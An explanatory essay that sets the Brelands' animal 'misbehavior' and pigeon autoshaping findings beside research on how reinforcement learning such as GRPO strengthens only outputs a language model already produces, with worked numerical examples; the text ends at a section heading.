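Timberlake and Lucas repeated the procedure in a larger chamber, giving four pigeons grain every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days. All four birds behaved almost identically. They often circled away from the hopper just after the grain dropped, then moved back and forth along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads, bumping the wall with their breasts and scratching it with their feet. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions, and its fragments included most of the routines Skinner had described. None of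 these birds pecked the wall, so the two laboratories' results differ on what pigeons do before food, but in both the birds behaved far more alike than coincidence would explain.

Other researchers taught pigeons to peck a key for grain, then delivered grain at similar intervals whether or not the birds pecked. The birds would still be pecking when the first free grain arrived, so chance pairings of pecks and grain should have kept the pecking going. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, pecking often fell to near zero instead. Chance pairings may still play a part. Timberlake and Lucas cite experiments in which animals kept behaving as if the old contingency held, and in their own birds a real contingency could change the behavior at the wall, within limits.

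Coincidental reinforcement does not explain the capsule dragging, which earned nothing, or why the pigs behaved alike. Coincidence might have led one pig to toss its coin and another to circle the bank, but the Brelands saw rooting in pig after pig.

### Objects that signal food

The coins, capsules and balls in the Brelands' exhibits all came shortly before food. The trainer meant the food to reward a pig for depositing a coin, but it also paired the coin with food. The pig could therefore learn by Pavlovian conditioning that coins predict food while it learned to deposit them.

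This kind of learning can lead pigeons to peck a key that lights up just before free grain arrives, as Brown and Jenkins (1968) showed in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*. Psychologists call this autoshaping. Another experiment, whose abstract appears on Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behavior analysts, presented lights and food independently of each other, and none of the birds learned to peck the key. Psychologists call the more general habit of approaching and touching a signal for reward sign-tracking, as opposed to goal-tracking, in which the animal goes to where the reward will arrive.

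Autoshaping alone does not rule out ordinary reinforcement, because grain follows the first peck at the light and could strengthen later pecks. In 1969 Williams and Williams ruled this out with an omission schedule, in which a given response cancels the reward. Their key lit up before grain, but a peck turned off the light and canceled the grain for that trial. Pecking the lit key could never earn food, and a bird that never pecked it would have eaten every time, but the pigeons kept pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that only one bird in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the grain. It adds that birds unable to stop could move their pecks to another lit key, where pecking did not cancel the grain.

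*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* describes a test of whether pigeons that lose food this way have learned the rule. When the key was red, a peck canceled the grain. When it was white, grain came whether or not the bird pecked, as often as the bird was earning it on red trials. The two colors thus predicted the same amount of food and differed only in whether a peck canceled it. All eight birds pecked substantially more at white, and they preferred white when both colors appeared together, according to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club. When the experimenters swapped the rules for the two colors, the birds' behavior changed to match. The pigeons had evidently learned which color's pecks canceled the grain, and they pecked less at that color but did not stop.

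The pigs' situation was a little different, since rooting a coin delayed the food but did not cancel it. In a later experiment closer to theirs, each peck by some of the pigeons postponed both the next change of light and the next grain. Those birds kept pecking, according to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club.

Moving toward food can be as hard to suppress as pecking. *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* describes an experiment by Hershberger in which a cup of food moved away from newborn chicks as they approached it. The chicks had to walk away from the food to get it, and they struggled to learn this.

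If a signal draws out an animal's response to food, the response should resemble the way the animal eats that food. In 1973 Jenkins and Moore compared how pigeons struck a lit key with how the birds ate grain and drank water, using high-speed photography, recordings of the force of each contact, and judges who rated films and videotapes. According to the abstract on Behaviorist Book Club, hungry birds that received grain made a grain-pecking movement on the key, which did not require that movement.

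The simplest explanation for these results is stimulus substitution, in which a signal for food comes to trigger the same reactions as the food itself. It accounts fairly well for the porpoises that swallowed their balls, and for the rats that were slower to give up a ball bearing when working for food than for water. It may also account for the baseball chickens, which chased a ball they had never touched. From inside the cage, they had seen the ball roll before their meals, so it could have become a signal for food before they had any chance to peck it.

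Time since the last meal can serve as a signal, just as an object can. On Staddon and Simmelhag's irregular schedule, the gap between meals was never between 13 and 21 seconds long, so if food had not come by the 13th second, it would not come before the 21st. Around the 13th second, one bird that had been pecking at the wall stopped briefly, turned in circles, and then went back to pecking.

Stimulus substitution leaves a good deal unexplained. In Timberlake and Lucas's first experiment, grain came at perfectly regular times and no bird pecked the wall, although in later experiments particular strains sometimes pecked, as did some birds after longer training. Staddon and Simmelhag mention a study by Rachlin in which a key lit up just before an electric shock stopped. Pigeons learned to peck that key too, and pecking is not an obvious reaction to shock. The theory also does not predict the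 dancing chicken, since a chicken eating from a feeder has no reason to scratch the floor.

### Feeding as a sequence

A chicken scratches when it is looking for food on the ground. Ethologists call this searching part of feeding appetitive behavior, and the eating that ends it consummatory behavior. Searching tends to vary more than eating, which takes much the same form each time. Staddon and Simmelhag saw a similar change in their pigeons, which might do any of several things just after food but became predictable as the next delivery approached.

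Timberlake and Lucas concluded that what Skinner called superstition consists of pieces of the pigeon's normal search for food. Frequent food brings out these pieces, and the surroundings help determine which ones appear. Psychologists call this view the behavior systems approach. Under stimulus substitution, by contrast, a signal just brings out the reaction to grain, so moving the hopper should not matter if the grain is the same. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the floor at the center of a large chamber, the pigeons circled, much as they do when foraging on the ground, instead of bobbing and bumping along the wall.

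Behavior systems theory explains more of the Brelands' cases than stimulus substitution does. A chicken that has to stand on a platform for 15 seconds is between meals, so it searches for food, and chickens search by scratching. The Brelands noticed that the scratching became more persistent as they lengthened the wait, as expected if a longer wait leaves more time for searching. Chickens pecked normally at capsules that lay still, but a rolling capsule moves a little like an insect, and some chickens grabbed it and pounded it on the floor.

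Laboratory rats handle a rolling ball bearing like prey without any training, but they approach it more after it has repeatedly come before food. So the feeding system may supply the form of the intruding behavior, while Pavlovian pairing of the object with food affects how often it appears.

The weakness of the approach is that a species has many feeding actions, so it is easy to find one that fits after the fact. Timberlake and Washburne's comparison of seven rodent species avoided this problem by ranking the species by natural diet before the test. A trainer planning a new exhibit would need to know in advance which part of the feeding sequence a wooden coin will bring out in a pig, and the approach gives only rough guidance on that. It also does not estimate how much food an animal will give up before it stops.

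### Innate and learned behavior in competition

Skinner's comparison of reinforcement with natural selection suggests a reply to the Brelands. Natural selection favors behavior over many generations and reinforcement favors it within one lifetime, so the two can favor conflicting behaviors in the same animal. A pig roots and carries coins with the same snout, so the more it roots, the less it carries. If that is right, drift shows that something besides reinforcement controls the pig's behavior, which is a smaller problem for conditioning theory than the "utter failure" the Brelands described.

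Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found signs of both influences in a single response. They timed how long the beak stayed on the key. On an omission schedule, almost all pecks lasted less than 20 milliseconds. On schedules that rewarded pecking, pecks generally lasted two to five times as long, although a bird's very first pecks were short on every procedure. Differential reinforcement changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal feeding and that food increases them directly, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences.

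The key records both kinds of peck as the same operant, so a count of key pecks can mix responses that follow the trainer's contingency with responses that don't. An omission schedule leaves mostly the second kind. Someone who counted only a pig's coin deposits would miss a similar mixture in how it handled the coins.

The reply is reasonable but hard to prove wrong, because a trainer can't predict which of the two competing influences will win, or by how much, until someone measures their strengths.

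### A model with numbers

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) gives a formal model of the competition. In the model, an animal learns the value of each action from its consequences, and separately learns how much reward to expect in the situation as a whole. The expected reward adds a bias toward one innate action, such as pecking. A weight, w, sets how much this bias counts relative to the learned values, from 0, where only the learned values matter, to 1, where only the bias does.

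In a simplified version of their omission example, a key lights up and a pigeon either withholds its peck and earns 1 unit of food, or pecks and earns 0. It has practiced enough to know both values. Let x be the chance that it withholds.

1. Withholding is worth 1 more than pecking, and this learned difference counts with weight 1 − w.
2. Food comes only on trials when the bird withholds, so the lit key predicts an average of x units of food. The bias toward pecking is therefore w times x.
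3. The net push toward withholding is (1 − w) − wx.
4. The logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the push into a probability. Multiplying by 5 first sets how sharply the bird favors the stronger option.

These steps give x = s(5[(1 − w) − wx]). The unknown x appears on both sides because the bird's behavior determines how much food the light predicts, and the predicted food in turn affects the behavior. Trying values of x until the two sides agree gives this table.

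| Weight on the innate bias (w) | Chance of withholding, and share of food earned (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

At w = 0.6, for example, the push is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.57, or about 0.06. Five times that is 0.29, and s(0.29) is 0.57. This bird loses 43% of its food even though it knows exactly how pecking affects its food. An animal can therefore show behavior that looks like drift even when it knows the contingency.

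The loss also limits itself, because a bird that pecks more gets less food, which makes the light a weaker predictor of food and so weakens the bias. Even at w = 1, where learned values have no weight, the bird withholds its pecks about a quarter of the time.

The same numbers roughly reproduce the experiment with red and white keys. On the white key, food comes on 57% of trials whatever the bird does, so pecking and withholding have the same learned value and only the bias affects the choice. The chance of withholding is s(−5 × 0.6 × 0.57), or about 0.15. The model bird pecks on 85% of white trials and 43% of red ones. The real birds also pecked substantially more at white.

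Fitting the model to a particular animal is harder. With the multiplier set at 5, a pigeon collects more than 90% of the food only if w is below about 0.3, and only one bird in Williams and Williams's first experiment collected that much. But a bird with a smaller multiplier, which chooses more haphazardly, would also miss food, so the percentage collected is not enough to distinguish a strong bias from haphazard choice.

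When the rewarded action is also the innate one, the learned value and the innate bias both make it more likely. Dayan and colleagues use this to explain why autoshaping can get a pigeon to peck sooner than ordinary reward for pecks. A trainer who picks a task that suits the species gets the same benefit.

Their second example was a simulated animal in an 8-by-12-square maze, with food behind a fence and a light elsewhere that it had learned to associate with food. As w increased, the animal's path to the food bent toward the light, and eventually it went to the light from almost anywhere. They compared this with Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the other side of a fence. Dogs released some distance away ran around the fence, while dogs released close to it ran straight toward the food and failed to reach it. All the dogs had the same goal, so the error came from how the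 closer dogs moved toward the food.

### Holding still to win

People show a milder form of the same error. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012), 47 adults learned by trial and error whether to press a button after each of four abstract pictures. One picture required pressing to win £1, one pressing to avoid losing £1, one not pressing to win, and one not pressing to avoid losing. The right choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time, and each picture appeared 60 times.

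The human counterpart of the pigeon's omission schedule is a task in which people win money by not pressing a button. People were better at learning to press when it won money than when it avoided a loss, and better at learning not to press when that avoided a loss than when it won money. Two participants got more than 80% right with the pictures for each of the other three combinations, but they rarely held back when not pressing would win them money.

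Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models of these choices. The best one added a constant tendency to press and a second tendency that rose with the reward a person expected from the picture and fell with the expected loss. It predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance. Thirty of them did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum and part of the midbrain, areas involved in learning from reward, rose with the learned value of pressing and fell with the learned value of not pressing. This suggests that these areas tie value to action. The scans did not reveal a separate region for the bias.

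Later studies disagree about where the bias enters. Expected reward might make people press more regardless of what they have learned (a response bias), or people might learn too much from rewarded presses and too little from punished inaction (a learning bias). *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases* reports evidence of both, while *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* supports only the response bias. A response bias can also keep pigeons pecking a lit key under an omission schedule, but learning too much from rewarded pecks cannot, because no peck at the key is ever rewarded.

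### Why the trouble starts late

The human results differ from drift in how behavior changes with training. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* describes a response bias of fixed size, which matters less as people learn how much the two actions differ in value, whereas the Brelands' pigs did well at first and became worse over weeks or months.

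The Dayan model does not produce that pattern on its own. In the simulations, the bird begins with an even chance of pecking and settles near its final level without a long period of good performance in between. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the animal's control of its own behavior changes with practice. Early on, it chooses by working out what each action will lead to, so it can foresee what it would lose by an innate action and avoid it more easily. After long practice it acts out of habit, using stored values that compete directly with the innate bias. In the simplified example, a rise in w from 0.2 to 0.6 would cut correct responses from 95% to 57% with no change in the schedule. Dayan and colleagues proposed testing this explanation with brain lesions known to shift the balance between the two kinds of control.

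A slow change of control would account for the pigs. But the raccoon had trouble from the day the metal box appeared, and the baseball chickens misbehaved as soon as the cage was gone, so a slow change isn't needed to explain either case. A stronger signal, or a new chance to reach it, may be enough to cause the misbehavior.

Dayan and colleagues describe an unsettled debate about whether hunger changes Pavlovian values directly or only after further learning. Suppose that hunger simply doubles the value of food everywhere in the simplified example. At w = 0.6 the bird then withholds on 60% of trials, up from 57%, and at w = 0.8 on 34%, down from 38%. Hunger makes the mostly correct bird slightly better and the mostly wrong one slightly worse, because it strengthens both the incentive to withhold and the Pavlovian pull to peck. Changes that small would be easy to miss, as they may have been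 in the ball-bearing experiments, where hunger had no detectable effect on how long rats took to let go. They are too small to explain why pigs became so slow that they could not earn enough to eat.

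## Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a language model produces

Reinforcement learning trains a language model only on answers that it has sampled, just as food can reward a rat for pressing a lever only after the rat has pressed it. This limitation is easier to study in a model because researchers can write down the learning rule exactly, train identical copies of the model in different ways, and sample thousands of answers before training to see what the model already does.

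### The policy-gradient update

Most of this training uses a rule that researchers call the policy gradient. Suppose the model receives a prompt x and produces an output y, and a checking program gives that output a reward r. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters, θ, by

Δθ = η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that output, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The learning rate η scales the step, and the baseline b is a reference level of reward. Outputs that score above the baseline become more probable and those that score below it less probable, in proportion to the difference.

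The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this rule gives every token in the rollout the same weight. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, the detour becomes more probable too.

A toy model with one adjustable number, z, shows how the speed of learning depends on the starting point. Let the model succeed with probability p = s(z), where s is the logistic function from the pigeon example, and let η be 1 and b be 0.5.

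1. After a success, the reward is 0.5 above the baseline, and z rises by 0.5 × (1 − p).
2. After a failure, the reward is 0.5 below the baseline. Making failure less likely makes success more likely, so z rises here too, by 0.5 × p.
3. Successes occur with probability p and failures with probability 1 − p, so the average rise is p(1 − p) per output.

A model that succeeds half the time gains 0.25 per output on average. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time gains about 0.005, one-fiftieth as much, and a model that never succeeds gains nothing. Any other fixed baseline gives the same averages.

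### When every rollout fails

In practice the baseline is often not fixed. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, the baseline is 0.125, so the correct rollout scores 0.875 above it and each wrong one 0.125 below. GRPO then usually divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which gives about 2.6 and −0.4. If all eight fail, the baseline and every difference from it are zero, so the update is zero. The update is also zero if all eight succeed, because every rollout's reward equals the average.

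An animal that stops getting food behaves differently for a while, as Verplanck's rats did when they bit and shook the lever. But when all eight of a model's rollouts on a prompt fail under GRPO, the failures don't change the model. It draws its next eight rollouts from the same probabilities unless training on other prompts shifts the shared parameters.

At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 4%. The table gives the share of groups that contain both a success and a failure and so produce an update.

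| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Larger groups of rollouts spread the successes over more of the updates, but they don't produce more successes per rollout. At a success rate of 0.5%, 8,000 rollouts contain about 40 successes however the engineers group them. When a group contains only one success, the update is also noisy, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out, because the model learns how to succeed on that prompt from a single example.

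A model's average success rate can overstate how much it is likely to learn from training. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, measured a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems. Its average success rate was 32.5%, which would leave 56% of two-rollout groups without an update if every problem were equally hard. The actual share was 90%, because the model failed every time on 57.5% of the problems and succeeded every time on another 22.5%. With groups of four, 200 training steps raised its accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%.

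They then replaced the group average with a fixed baseline of 0.5 and changed nothing else. Accuracy reached an average of 73.8% over seven runs. With this baseline, the model does learn from a group of eight failures, because each failed output becomes less probable and the alternatives become more probable. This is closer to extinction in animals. So the rule that a model learns nothing when every rollout fails holds for baselines taken from the group, but not for the policy gradient in general.

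But learning with a fixed baseline still depends on the model's repertoire. In the toy model, a failure raises z by 0.5 × p, which shrinks toward zero as p does. Making a failed answer less likely mostly raises the probability of other answers the model was already likely to give. Nie and colleagues found that their method mainly made existing solutions easier to find. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved only 2.2 percentage points more of the problems than it had before training.

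*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a small test in which a model had to press colored buttons in the right order. When the passcode was green, blue, red, the model already got it right 60% of the time, and GRPO raised that to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was red, red, green, groups of 256 rollouts contained no success, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce and the model stayed at zero. A person could have tried the combinations one at a time and crossed off the failures, but the model starts each rollout with no record of what it tried in the others.

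Making the model's choices more random may not help much either. *POPE* (2026) describes rewarding variety in individual tokens for a model that could not solve most of its training problems. The share of problems with no correct answer in eight rollouts stayed almost the same. Changing individual words rarely produces a different plan for solving a problem.

### Knowing the parts but never producing the whole

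In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether a model that has mastered every part of a task can learn the whole task from reward. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit and dropped any carry. Applied in that order to 48215, they give 82154 and then 12154. Each problem chained two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the answer, so a lucky guess at the answer received no reward.

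Three small models first received different lessons through supervised training, which makes worked examples more probable, much as pretraining does. Every version then went through the same 150 GRPO updates three times. Before and after this reinforcement learning, Qu sampled 64 answers to each of 150 new problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each time.

| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
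|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the digit only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |
| Moving the digit only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |

After training in both operations, all three models performed each one almost perfectly on its own, but none produced a correct combination in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning left the two Qwen models at zero. Training on 300 examples of the combination raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate from zero to 19%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87%. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, but only after the examples had led to some successes.

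Unlike the dog learning to roll over, fetch and sit, Qu's models did each part correctly nearly every time, so multiplying the chances would predict that they would nearly always complete the whole task. They did not, apparently because they had trouble choosing the next operation and moving on to it. A trainer who tested each part separately would have missed this problem.

Gemma, the exception, seems to follow the same rule. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts at the test problems would fail about 64% of the time, so Gemma's score of zero was weak evidence that it could not combine the operations. A few successes were apparently enough for reward to start working. Qu looked for these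 successes only after seeing the result, so this explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

The last row shows another way a test can miss a skill. These models had been trained on the adding operation only in combination with other operations, and they almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. They still used it correctly within some complete answers, and reward strengthened those uses. Qu's models were small and the task was artificial, with parts that the experimenter knew in advance, whereas most real tasks don't divide so clearly into parts.

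### Supplying the first success

The combined examples worked roughly like a trainer lifting a dog's paw. But supervised training also directly makes the demonstrated output more probable, without any reward, so the beluga that copied another whale's movements may be a closer comparison.

*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes one way to help a model start earning reward on hard problems it has always failed. The method combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions to make worked answers, and the model trains on these before reinforcement learning begins.

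In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first tries a problem unaided and tries again with guidance only if every attempt fails. Suppose its success rate is 0.5% without guidance and 20% with it. The chance of at least one success in sixteen unaided attempts is about 8%. With eight unaided attempts followed by eight guided ones, the chance is 1 − 0.995⁸ × 0.8⁸, or about 84%. Like the dog, the model eventually has to manage without help.

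Rewording a task can also help a model succeed at it for the first time. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) does this for robots that act on written instructions. A second model identifies where the robot fails and rewrites the task as prompts that the robot can follow more easily. If a prompt leads to even occasional success, reinforcement learning can make success more frequent, including on tasks where the robot initially never succeeded. Dog trainers similarly use targets to prompt a behavior that they can then reinforce.

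However, too much supervised training can do harm. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) connects overtraining on examples with a loss of variety in a model's outputs. At the worst point in its reinforcement learning, 85% of groups produced no update. Steady reward can similarly narrow the range of places a pigeon pecks.

### Habits that help a model improve

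A model that sometimes succeeds can also lack the problem-solving habits it needs to benefit from reward. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both began with similarly low scores. Qwen improved abruptly around step 30 and finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%.

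Before any reward, Qwen showed four habits much more often than Llama: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps), and backward chaining (working back from the target). But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the improvement.

The researchers therefore primed Llama with a short round of supervised training on Countdown solutions that another model had written to display the habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left it at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Surprisingly, examples that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so seeing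 how to search evidently mattered more to Llama than seeing the right answers.

In a model primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. When a model was primed with only backtracking and one of the two declining habits, that second habit persisted. Countdown rewards searching through combinations, so a different task might favor different habits.

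Priming taught the habits only on Countdown problems, so the researchers also tried to teach them through more general text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text displayed the habits, rewrote both sets in the same question-and-answer format, and continued pretraining Llama on one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if it had trained on the set rich in the habits, but improved little if it had trained on the other. The habits are the most likely cause, since the two sets had the same format and the same length, 8.3 million tokens. The researchers still tested improvement on Countdown, so the experiment suggests that a model can learn the habits from more general text, but does not yet show that they help with other problems.

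Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the starting repertoire more tightly. They invented an arithmetic with eleven relabeled symbols and two kinds of problem, one easiest to solve by working forward and the other by working backward. Some copies of a model learned only the forward method, some only the backward method, and some a random mixture. All three groups scored about 80% before reinforcement learning, so their accuracy did not distinguish them. After identical training on longer problems, the forward-only copies leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%, while the mixed copies reached at least 95%.

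The copies with a mix of methods improved mainly by learning which method suited which problem. Copies with only one method got better at applying it to suitable problems and made essentially no progress on the others. The researchers saw no new method emerge in any copy.

### Absent, or present but rarely shown

Llama before priming and Qu's Qwen models before the combined examples both failed to improve, but they may have had the ability and seldom used it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They made Olmo-3-7B, a pretrained model, begin every answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", and let it write the rest. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. They changed no parameters, and the opening gives no hint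 about how to solve the problems.

They found such openings without using the correct answers. They listed openings the model was already fairly likely to produce, sampled several answers after each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the best opening was "Alright," and accuracy rose from 72% to 87%.

Reinforcement learning favored the same openings, raising the probability of "Okay" from 14% to 65% in Olmo and of "Alright," from 4% to 58% in Qwen. Wang and colleagues gave the models the same text before and after this training and compared their predictions for the next token. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens and little after that. So in these runs, reward mostly taught the models to begin in a way that led to reasoning they could already do.

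Wang and colleagues compare this to Pavlov's dogs, since a word with no particular meaning had come to bring out careful reasoning. In Olmo's later training text, "Okay" began 83% of the artificially generated examples of reasoning. To test whether that was the cause, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text and trained the model again. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited text. (Both models had much less of this training than the released version, so their scores were lower.)

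Inserting the cue "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled accuracy, but inserting it later made accuracy worse than with no cue. None of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and earlier work had reported that Llama models gain little from reinforcement learning. The researchers studied reinforcement learning applied directly to pretrained models, but longer training in several stages may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

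Repeated sampling is another way to look for a hidden ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 word problems that a small mathematical model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. However, longer training in the same work also modestly improved reasoning.

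Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning is limited to strengthening what a model already produces. Yue and colleagues (2025), whose work Qu summarizes, found that trained models do much better than their originals on a single attempt, but that the originals often catch up when both get many attempts. They took this as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Other work that Qu cites suggests that it can do more. Yuan and colleagues (2025) withheld every combination of two skills and found that reinforcement learning could still teach the combination, which transferred to new settings. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to partly pretrained models and improved their results even with many attempts.

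Much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts count as a fair test of what a model can do. A solution that the model produces once in a million tries will almost certainly not appear in 64 attempts. If reward then makes that solution common, one researcher can call it a new ability and another can call it an old one made more frequent. People could disagree in much the same way about whether the pigeons that played ping-pong learned a new behavior.

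### Rewards that follow the model's own answers

Producing a successful output is not enough to strengthen it if the reward doesn't depend on that output. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested this with a yoked control, as Page and Neuringer did with pigeons. Schulz paired copies of one model, which start out identical, whereas two animals always differ somewhat, and those differences can bias the comparison.

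In each round, the model, Qwen3-0.6B, made two choices in a row between A and B. For one copy, choosing B and then A brought a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence brought one 10% of the time. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order whatever it chose. Both copies also received a small penalty for choosing B first. Over eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and the yoked copies gave it in 634. The yoked copies mostly learned to avoid the penalty. Both got the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the rewards depended on the model's choices, as it did with Skinner's free and earned pellets.

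Each copy then learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster than its yoked partner, though both kinds ended at about the same level. To find out whether control had sped up learning or the lack of it had slowed learning down, Schulz trained reference copies that received no reward during the first stage. They learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so most of the difference was a benefit of control.

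But the copies in control had also practiced different answers. When Schulz trained further copies on those answers without the rewards, they gained most of the advantage. A second experiment therefore gave both copies of each pair the same prewritten list of answers and the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed the same answer sequence, and the other's came at random. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs.

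Schulz's experiment supports the idea that rewards tied to a model's output have an effect that the same number of unconnected rewards does not. But it used only two small models playing button games, only some of their parameters could change, and the starting model had already learned the sequence that later earned the reward. Any training that pushes consistently in one direction might have the same effect, with or without reward. Schulz also tested only rewards that were fully tied to the output or not tied to it at all, whereas in real training a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers weakens the link between answer and reward without breaking it.

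## Successive approximation in machine training

A model that never succeeds at a task learns almost nothing from a score that rewards only complete success. A dog trainer with this problem would start by rewarding something less than the finished trick. Engineers have several ways of doing the same with machines, and have called more than one of them "shaping."

### Three procedures with the same purpose

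A trainer teaching a dog to jump raises the criterion as the dog improves. A 40-centimeter jump might earn food on Monday and nothing on Thursday, because by then the dog often jumps higher.

In reward shaping, engineers add terms to the reward function to guide learning, usually by crediting partial progress. The function then stays the same throughout training, so a simulated dog would earn the same bonus for a 40-centimeter jump on the last day as on the first.

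A curriculum changes the task, moving the learner from easy problems to harder ones, and engineers can reserve the reward for complete success at every stage. The simulated dog would clear a low fence many times before trying a high one.

| Procedure | What changes during training | Does an early approximation keep earning reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's shaping | Which responses earn reward | No |
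| Reward shaping | Nothing | Yes |
| Curriculum | How hard the task is | Only while the easy tasks last |

A curriculum works because a model succeeds much more often on an easier version of a task. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right 60% of the time. It will solve about 0.6% of ten-step problems (0.6¹⁰) but 36% of two-step problems. If training on two-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% a step, it will solve about 35% of ten-step problems without having practiced any. This calculation assumes that a model can learn everything it needs for long problems by practicing short ones. That wasn't true of Qu's models, which mastered two operations separately but still couldn't combine them.

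The terms "shaping" and "curriculum" overlap in practice. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, used "shaping" to mean altering the task itself, which is also a curriculum if the altered physics makes the task easier at first.

### Robots that built on innate behavior

Some early work on robots tried to copy the trainer's procedure directly. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, described a computer model of shaping and ran it on a mobile robot. (Instrumental conditioning is another name for operant conditioning.) The robot started with innate behaviors, each a sequence of actions with conditions for starting each action. Reward edited these sequences rather than creating new actions, and the robot learned several distinct tasks from the same innate behavior.

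In *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control* (1997), Saksida and Touretzky explained that editing a behavior could change the size of an action or shift its direction. Their robot, Amelia, had a gripper and a color video camera. It already chased objects, and every task they taught it was a variation on this. Because the tasks were all close to what the robot already did, it is hard to say how far editing can go.

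In *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, Touretzky and Saksida (1997) listed features of animal training that they thought simple reinforcement learning lacked, including conditioned reinforcers, such as a clicker, and contingencies that shift as training goes on. Their model learned a memory task in stages, much as animals do. They had to add the rising criterion because a standard reward function doesn't have one.

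### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

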